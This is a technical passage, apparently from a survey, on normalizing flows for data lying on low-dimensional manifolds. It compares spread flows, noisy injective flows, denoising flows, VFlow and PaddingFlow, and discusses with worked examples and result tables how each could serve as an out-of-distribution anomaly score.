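Zhang and colleagues' spread flow adds noise in the latent space. Its base distribution is a Gaussian with covariance AAᵀ instead of a standard Gaussian, where A is a learned D × D lower triangular matrix. A starts as the identity, so the base is initially a standard Gaussian. If AAᵀ falls to rank K, the base covers only a flat K-dimensional subspace, which the network bends into a K-dimensional surface in the input space. The network still has D inputs and D outputs. For 32 by 32 colour images, A adds about 4.7 million parameters.

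A Gaussian that has lost rank has no density over the latent space, and neither do the encoded data if the inputs lie on a surface. Maximum likelihood therefore breaks down on both sides. Zhang and colleagues add the same noise, N(0, σ²I), to both distributions and compare the results. If Q is the distribution of the encoded data g(x) and P is the base distribution, the spread KL divergence is

KL(Q with noise ‖ P with noise)

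Both noisy distributions have densities, so the divergence is always well defined. It is zero only if Q and P themselves are equal, because adding Gaussian noise to two different distributions never makes them the same. If Q and P are equal in the latent space, the model also matches the data in the input space, because g is invertible.

The noisy base distribution is simply N(0, AAᵀ + σ²I), so its density has a formula even when AAᵀ has lost rank. The divergence splits into two terms:

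−H(g(x) + ε) − average of log N(g(x) + ε; 0, AAᵀ + σ²I)

H is the entropy of the noisy encoded data. Training drops this term and works on the other one:

1. Draw a batch of training inputs.
2. Encode each input as z = g(x).
3. Add fresh noise ε with variance σ² = 0.0001 to every latent coordinate.
4. Adjust g and A to raise the average of log N(z + ε; 0, AAᵀ + σ²I).

Without the entropy term, a network that could change volume would do well on the training objective by sending all inputs to the origin and shrinking A to zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore make g volume-preserving. In each coupling layer of their smaller models, they subtract the average log-scale from every log-scale, so the log-scales sum to zero. The layer can then stretch some directions only by shrinking others, while A adjusts the overall volume of the base distribution.

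### The dropped entropy term

If the data have a density, a volume-preserving map leaves their entropy unchanged. The entropy after adding noise still depends on the map, but only slightly when the noise is weak. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a standard Gaussian in the plane. One volume-preserving map turns its variances into 2 and 1/2, and another into 3 and 1/3. Adding noise with variance 1 makes the two entropies differ by 0.085 nats. With the variance of 0.0001 that they use in training, the difference would be 0.00004 nats.

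This argument fails for data on a surface, whose entropy is undefined. Zhang and colleagues prove that the training loop then minimises an upper bound on the spread KL divergence. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues object in their 2024 survey that this bound is not tight at the optimum, so training is not guaranteed to find the right distribution.

The data on the horizontal axis show how the gap can matter. For any c, the map from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁/c, c·x₂) preserves area. When c is above 1, it squeezes the data along the axis, and the stretching across the axis has no effect because x₂ is 0. The base distribution can match the encoded data perfectly at every c, so the true divergence is always zero and the squeezing doesn't improve the fit. Yet the training objective improves by 2.3 nats when c rises from 1 to 10.

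This may not happen in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained models on a two-dimensional toy dataset and on the grey squares, with and without an approximation of the entropy term, and found that the entropy of the encoded data differed negligibly. For real images, they also add noise to the training data and gradually reduce it, which gives the data some thickness and penalises stretching across the surface.

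### The anomaly score of a spread flow

Zhang and colleagues do not propose an anomaly score, but the noisy base distribution suggests one:

score(x) = log N(g(x); 0, AAᵀ + σ²I)

Because g preserves volume, this is the exact log-likelihood of a full-dimensional flow whose base is the noisy Gaussian. It isn't the density of the noise-free model, which is defined only on the surface.

Suppose the latent space has two coordinates, with AAᵀ = diag(1, 0) and σ² = 0.0001. The noisy base then has a variance of 1.0001 along the surface and 0.0001 across it. A step of 0.05 from the origin along the surface lowers the score by 0.05²/2.0002, or about 0.001 nats. The same step off the surface lowers it by 0.05²/0.0002 = 12.5 nats. An input 0.03 off the surface is as anomalous as one three standard deviations out along it, since both lose 4.5 nats.

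With a noise variance of 0.01, the step off the surface would lower the log-likelihood by only 0.125 nats. Zhang and colleagues chose the variance to make training work, not to reflect how far normal data lie from the surface, yet it determines the anomaly score. The contraction described above has a similar effect. At c = 10, an input 0.05 from the axis has z₂ = 0.5, and its log-likelihood falls by 1,250 nats instead of 12.5, although both models fit the data equally well. A user could use held-out normal data to calibrate the penalty for leaving the surface, but a single variance for all directions would still be a crude model.

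The large likelihood penalty for moving off the surface also gives low-variance directions a lot of influence. Duarte and colleagues note that flows can assign higher likelihoods to OOD data than to training data when these directions dominate.

Zhang and colleagues report no OOD test. For colour images, their network is a volume-preserving version of Glow, similar to the constant-volume Glow that assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on. The learned base distribution might change that ranking, but no published measurement shows whether it does.

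### Rank as an estimate of intrinsic dimension

Unlike the injective flows, a spread flow can estimate the number of latent dimensions from normal data alone. If the model matches the data, the rank of AAᵀ equals the intrinsic dimension of the data. In practice, the estimate is the number of eigenvalues of AAᵀ that are clearly above zero.

| Training data | Expected dimension | Eigenvalues clearly above zero |
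|---|---|---|
| Sine curve in the plane | 1 | 1 |
| S-shaped sheet in three dimensions | 2 | 2 |
| Grey squares, 1,024 pixels | 1 | 1 |
| Generated digits, 5 latent coordinates | 5 | 5 |
| Generated digits, 10 latent coordinates | 10 | 10 |
| MNIST | 12 to 14, from earlier estimates | 11 to 14 |
| CelebA, 3,072 pixel values | unknown | about 2,700 |

The method works well on data whose intrinsic dimension is known. On real digits, however, the eigenvalues decline without a clear break, and Zhang and colleagues point out that different digits may have different intrinsic dimensions.

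The estimate for CelebA is about a hundred times the dimension that Pope and colleagues found for CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high number to redundancy and randomness in the colour channels. Another possible reason is that the rank counts flat directions. A circle has one intrinsic dimension but spans two flat ones, so if the network fails to straighten a curved surface, the rank will be too high. The results for colour images are also not entirely consistent, because Zhang and colleagues report in the appendix that about half of the eigenvalues converge to zero, far more than an estimate of 2,700 would imply.

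The estimated dimension is also not the best one for generating images. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the 512 largest eigenvalues, the FID for CelebA was 44.8 (lower is better), compared with 63.1 for the 3,000 largest. A competing injective flow with 512 dimensions had an FID of 105.1. They saw no consistent improvement over Glow on colour images overall.

### Noisy injective flows

Cunningham and colleagues add the noise after the map to the input space. A noisy injective flow draws a short latent vector z, maps it to a point f(z) on a surface, and adds noise ε. Its density is a convolution:

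p(x) = ∫ p_Z(z) · p_ε(x − f(z)) dz

The integral averages the noise density over all points of the surface, weighted by how often the model produces them. If the noise is Gaussian in all directions, every input gets a positive density, so the model scores points off the surface without a separate distance penalty.

For a curved surface, the integral usually has no formula. A VAE has the same difficulty and trains an encoder to get around it. Cunningham and colleagues instead derive a distribution over latent vectors directly from the noise, which they call the stochastic inverse:

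q(z|x) = p_ε(x − f(z)) / ∫ p_ε(x − f(z′)) dz′

It favours latent vectors whose outputs are close to x, whether or not those vectors are common. With Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, the most probable z belongs to the point on the surface nearest to x. The stochastic inverse leads to a likelihood bound:

log p(x) ≥ average of log p_Z(z) over q(z|x) + log ∫ p_ε(x − f(z)) dz

The first term measures how common the corresponding surface positions are. The second penalises distance from the surface and corrects for how f stretches space.

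For example, suppose f(z) = (z, 0), the noise has standard deviation 0.1 in both directions, and the input is (1, 0.1). The stochastic inverse is then a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1.

1. The first term is −0.919 − ½(1² + 0.1²) = −1.424.
2. The second term is the noise density at a distance of 0.1, or −0.919 + 2.303 − 0.5 = 0.884.
3. The bound is −0.540 nats, while the exact log-likelihood is −0.535.

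The gap grows with distance from the centre, reaching 0.495 nats at (10, 0.1). A detector that used the bound would therefore treat distant inputs as somewhat more anomalous than the density implies. The error is harmless in this example, but on a strongly curved surface it could vary less predictably between inputs.

### The Gaussian case

If f is linear, f(z) = Az + b, and both z and the noise are Gaussian, the integral has a closed form:

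p(x) = N(x; b, AAᵀ + Σ)

Here Σ is the covariance of the noise. The formula has the same structure as the noisy base of a spread flow, except that A has only as many columns as there are latent coordinates.

A flat surface is a poor model of images, so in their main experiments Cunningham and colleagues replace the standard Gaussian base of a network similar to Glow with this Gaussian. The invertible network still transforms all 3,072 coordinates of a colour image, and, as in a spread flow, only the base distribution has a low-dimensional structure. The likelihood is exact, apart from the bound that dequantisation introduces.

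The new base adds little flexibility. One can produce any Gaussian with full-rank covariance by applying an invertible linear layer to a standard Gaussian, so the model is equivalent to the original flow with one more linear layer. The results with 64 latent coordinates reflect this:

| Dataset | Bits per dimension, plain flow | Bits per dimension, noisy injective | FID, plain flow | FID, noisy injective |
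|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.518 | 1.506 | 42.77 | 23.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.072 | 1.069 | 78.58 | 80.15 |
| CelebA | 0.852 | 0.839 | 63.07 | 30.96 |

(The CIFAR-10 values are far below the 3.35 bits reported for Glow, so they probably come from differently prepared images and are comparable only with each other.)

The likelihoods barely change, while the FID falls by about half on two datasets. The improvement in FID comes from a factor s that multiplies the noise covariance when the model generates images. Cunningham and colleagues chose s using part of the training set. At s = 0, every generated image lies exactly on the learned surface. On CIFAR-10, such images were worse than those from the plain flow, and Cunningham and colleagues suspect that the dataset does not satisfy the manifold hypothesis.

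A detector could use the same factor to set how heavily it penalises points off the surface, since the penalty for a given deviation in the base is roughly proportional to 1/s. Cunningham and colleagues did not try this and report no OOD test. The model at s = 1 uses a full-width Glow and has almost the same average likelihood as the plain flow, so there is no obvious reason why it would rank house numbers differently, but this would need to be tested.

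A deeper version puts a small flow with 128 coordinates before the change of dimension, which lets the model learn a more complicated distribution on the surface. This makes the latent distribution non-Gaussian, so the closed form no longer applies.

### Denoising flows

One can also add noise to the training data and leave the flow as it is. Horvat and Pfister (2021), in *Denoising Normalizing Flow*, call this step inflation. Their method then separates the noise from the data inside the latent vector:

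1. Draw a training input x and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to get x̃.
2. Pass x̃ through a full-width flow and split the result into u, the first d coordinates, and v, the remaining D − d.
3. Compute the density of u with a second, d-dimensional flow, and the density of v with a fixed Gaussian whose variance is σ².
4. Set v to zero and run the full-width flow backwards to get a reconstruction x̂.
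5. Adjust both flows to raise the log-likelihood of x̃ and lower λ‖x − x̂‖², the weighted squared distance between the reconstruction and the clean input.

The last step trains the model to keep noise out of u, because u alone has to reproduce the clean input. A denoising flow uses the ordinary determinant of the full-width flow, whereas injective flows need a separate determinant for the map onto the surface. In one comparison, the denoising flow scored 500 points in one second, while Brehmer and Cranmer's manifold-learning flow took 188 seconds.

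To recover the density on the surface from the noisy density q, Horvat and Pfister divide by the peak height of the noise:

log p(x) = log q(x) + ½(D − d) · log(2πσ²), for x on the surface

For the data on the horizontal axis with σ = 0.1, the noisy density at the origin is 1.584. Multiplying by √(2π) · 0.1 gives 0.397 per unit of length, close to the true 0.399. The result is slightly low because the noise also spreads the data along the axis.

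Horvat and Pfister (2021) prove in *Density estimation on low-dimensional manifolds* that this deflation is exact when the noise is perpendicular to the surface and sufficiently weak, and the surface is smooth enough that almost every noisy point has a unique nearest point on it. Adding purely perpendicular noise requires knowing the surface, but they argue that noise in all directions is an excellent approximation when the intrinsic dimension is much smaller than the ambient one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues reply that it is unclear whether natural data satisfy the smoothness condition.

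Choosing σ requires a further assumption. According to *A Review of Change of Variable Formulas for Generative Modeling* (2023), the data must vary much less perpendicular to the surface than along it, so that the noise can be larger than the perpendicular variation but much smaller than the variation along the surface. The eigenvalues for MNIST decline gradually, which suggests that real images may have no such clear gap.

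Horvat and Pfister tested density estimation on a thin spiral in the plane. An ordinary flow's density collapsed onto isolated points, and the manifold-learning flow also failed to learn the distribution along the curve. The denoising flow learned it with a noise variance of 0.01, but collapsed like the ordinary flow when they set the noise to zero.

For anomaly detection, deflation does not change the ranking of points on the surface, because it adds the same constant to every log-density. It also provides no information about points off the surface. On the spiral, Horvat and Pfister set the density to zero wherever v exceeds σ/3, which amounts to a distance test with a fixed threshold. Only the likelihood of the noisy data over the full input space remains exact.

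The most relevant OOD measurements come from Razavi and colleagues, who trained Glow with a similar sum of log-likelihood and reconstruction error. Their models still ranked most images of house numbers above CIFAR-10 photographs. This result suggests that splitting the latent vector and penalising reconstruction errors are not enough to correct the ranking, although it does not isolate the effect of the noise.

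### Other ways to remove the noise

Some methods avoid splitting the latent vector. *SoftFlow* (2020) draws a different noise level for each training example and gives that level to the flow as an additional input. Setting the level to zero then generates clean data. A detector could not do the same, because data on a surface have no density at zero noise. It would have to score inputs at some positive level, and the choice of level would again affect how much the score depends on distance from the surface relative to position along it.

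*ManiFlow* (2022) uses a single noise level and makes no assumption about the intrinsic dimension. A flow trained on noisy data has its highest densities on or near the surface. The method generates a noisy point, then searches for a nearby point of higher likelihood, with a penalty for moving too far. Its purpose is to generate data, though the distance moved could in principle serve as an anomaly score.

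Tweedie's formula removes noise in a single step:

estimate of clean x = x̃ + σ² · ∇ log p(x̃)

The gradient ∇ log p points towards higher density. For the data on the horizontal axis, its second component is −x̃₂/σ², so the formula changes x̃₂ to exactly 0. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Deep Generative Models*, compared this method with noise alone and with conditioning on the noise level, as SoftFlow does. The FIDs for their flows were:

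| Training data | No noise | Noise only | Noise and Tweedie's formula | Noise level as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 137.2 | 103.2 | 105.6 | 87.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 110.5 | 72.3 | 70.6 | 73.3 |
| SVHN | 231.9 | 222.0 | 224.2 | 206.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 222.7 | 222.9 | 222.8 | 225.4 |

Adding noise helped considerably on the greyscale images but not on CIFAR-10. Removing it afterwards rarely improved results much further. The researchers suspect that the noise, usually with a standard deviation of 0.01, was too weak to prevent manifold overfitting, and they think it less likely that the manifold hypothesis is wrong. In their 2024 survey, they raise the same concern about denoising flows, SoftFlow and ManiFlow, whose likelihoods can remain numerically unstable.

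### What training noise could do to the ranking

None of these comparisons measured OOD detection, but the entropy explanation gives an idea of what adding equal noise to all images would do. Suppose that photographs vary by 0.004 in each of 3,046 surplus directions, and house numbers by 0.002 around the same centre. If a flow has learned the distribution of photographs perfectly, house numbers gain an average of ½(1 − 0.25) = 0.375 nats of log-likelihood over photographs per direction, or 1,142 nats in total.

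Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to all training and test images raises the variances to 0.000116 for photographs and 0.000104 for house numbers, and reduces the house numbers' advantage to 158 nats. Equal noise can therefore remove most of the advantage that comes from lower variance in these directions, but it cannot reverse it by itself. The ranking would then depend more on differences along the surface, which might or might not favour the photographs.

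This experiment differs from SPEM, which adds more noise to images that a classifier identifies as unfamiliar. Adding equal noise to every image doesn't require identifying the unfamiliar ones first. However, it also hides small details that might reveal an anomaly, since adding the same noise to two distributions can never increase the KL divergence between them.

### Extra coordinates

A flow's latent vector can also have more coordinates than the original input. *VFlow* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2020) aims to remove a bottleneck in coupling layers. The networks inside a coupling layer may compute thousands of features, but the layer can pass on only as many numbers as the input has, so the next layer has to compute its features from scratch. VFlow appends random coordinates e to the input x and trains a wider flow on the pair. The latent vector has as many coordinates as x and e combined,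 so the wider flow's latent and input dimensions still match.

The flow gives the exact density of the pair (x, e). The density of x alone is an integral over all values of e, which usually has no formula, so VFlow trains on a likelihood bound:

log p(x) ≥ average of log p(x, e) − log q(e|x) over q(e|x)

The distribution q(e|x), which generates the extra coordinates, is a small flow. In theory, the best bound is at least as high as the best likelihood of the original flow, because the wide flow can always copy the original one and pass the extra coordinates through as independent noise. In that case log p(x, e) − log q(e|x) equals log p(x) for every e, and the bound is exact. VFlow reached 2.98 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, a record for flows at the time.

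Once the flow uses the extra coordinates, the bound has a gap that depends on the input. Suppose that, under the model, x and e are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.8, and that q draws e independently of x. The gap is then 0.38 nats at x = 0 and 3.93 nats at x = 2. A better q would narrow the gap, but training improves q only on normal data, so the gap for unfamiliar inputs is unpredictable.

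Chen and colleagues estimate the likelihood itself by drawing several values of e, averaging the ratios p(x, e)/q(e|x) and taking the logarithm. The estimate approaches the exact value as the number of draws grows, but the flow must run once for each draw.

Nachman and Winterhalder (2023), in *ELSA*, use the same idea, known as an augmented normalising flow, to simulate particle collisions. Their extra coordinates are standard Gaussian noise, independent of the data. The allowed outcomes of a collision can form separate regions, which an ordinary flow has trouble representing. The extra coordinates can connect these regions and simplify the map. Here too the full likelihood cannot be computed, so they train the flow on a bound.

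*PaddingFlow* applies noise in both places. Meng, Xia and Wang (2024), in *PaddingFlow*, turn each input into

x′ = (x + ε_d, ε_p)

where ε_d is optional noise on the data and ε_p fills the padding coordinates. An ordinary flow then learns the density of x′, and one drops the padding from whatever it generates. With one padding coordinate and weak data noise, the earth mover's distance between generated and real data fell from 0.116 to 0.105 on a table with 6 columns. This distance measures how far one would have to move the points of one set to match the other. On a table with 43 columns, it hardly changed.

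Padding alone cannot remove the mismatch between intrinsic and ambient dimension, although Meng and colleagues present it as a remedy. If the data lie on a line in the plane, one padding coordinate turns the line into a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. The sheet has no volume, so the padded data still have no density, and the likelihood still has no maximum. Only the optional noise ε_d adds variation in the missing direction. The extra coordinates in VFlow and *ELSA* have the same limit, because they add variation in new dimensions but do not move the data off their original surface.

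Meng and colleagues evaluate their models with distances because they found no way to compute a likelihood unaffected by the padding. The VFlow bound would partly solve this problem. It subtracts the log-density of the padding noise from the log-likelihood of the padded input and averages the result over several draws. Meng and colleagues also distrust the likelihood because, when they trained flows to find joint angles for robot arms, it kept rising long after four measures of the solutions' accuracy had stopped improving.

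*VFlow*, *ELSA* and *PaddingFlow* are designed to improve density models, simulations or samples, and none reports an OOD test. A detector built on them would have to replace the exact likelihood with a bound or a random estimate, and it would still give high scores to images whose pixels are easy to predict.
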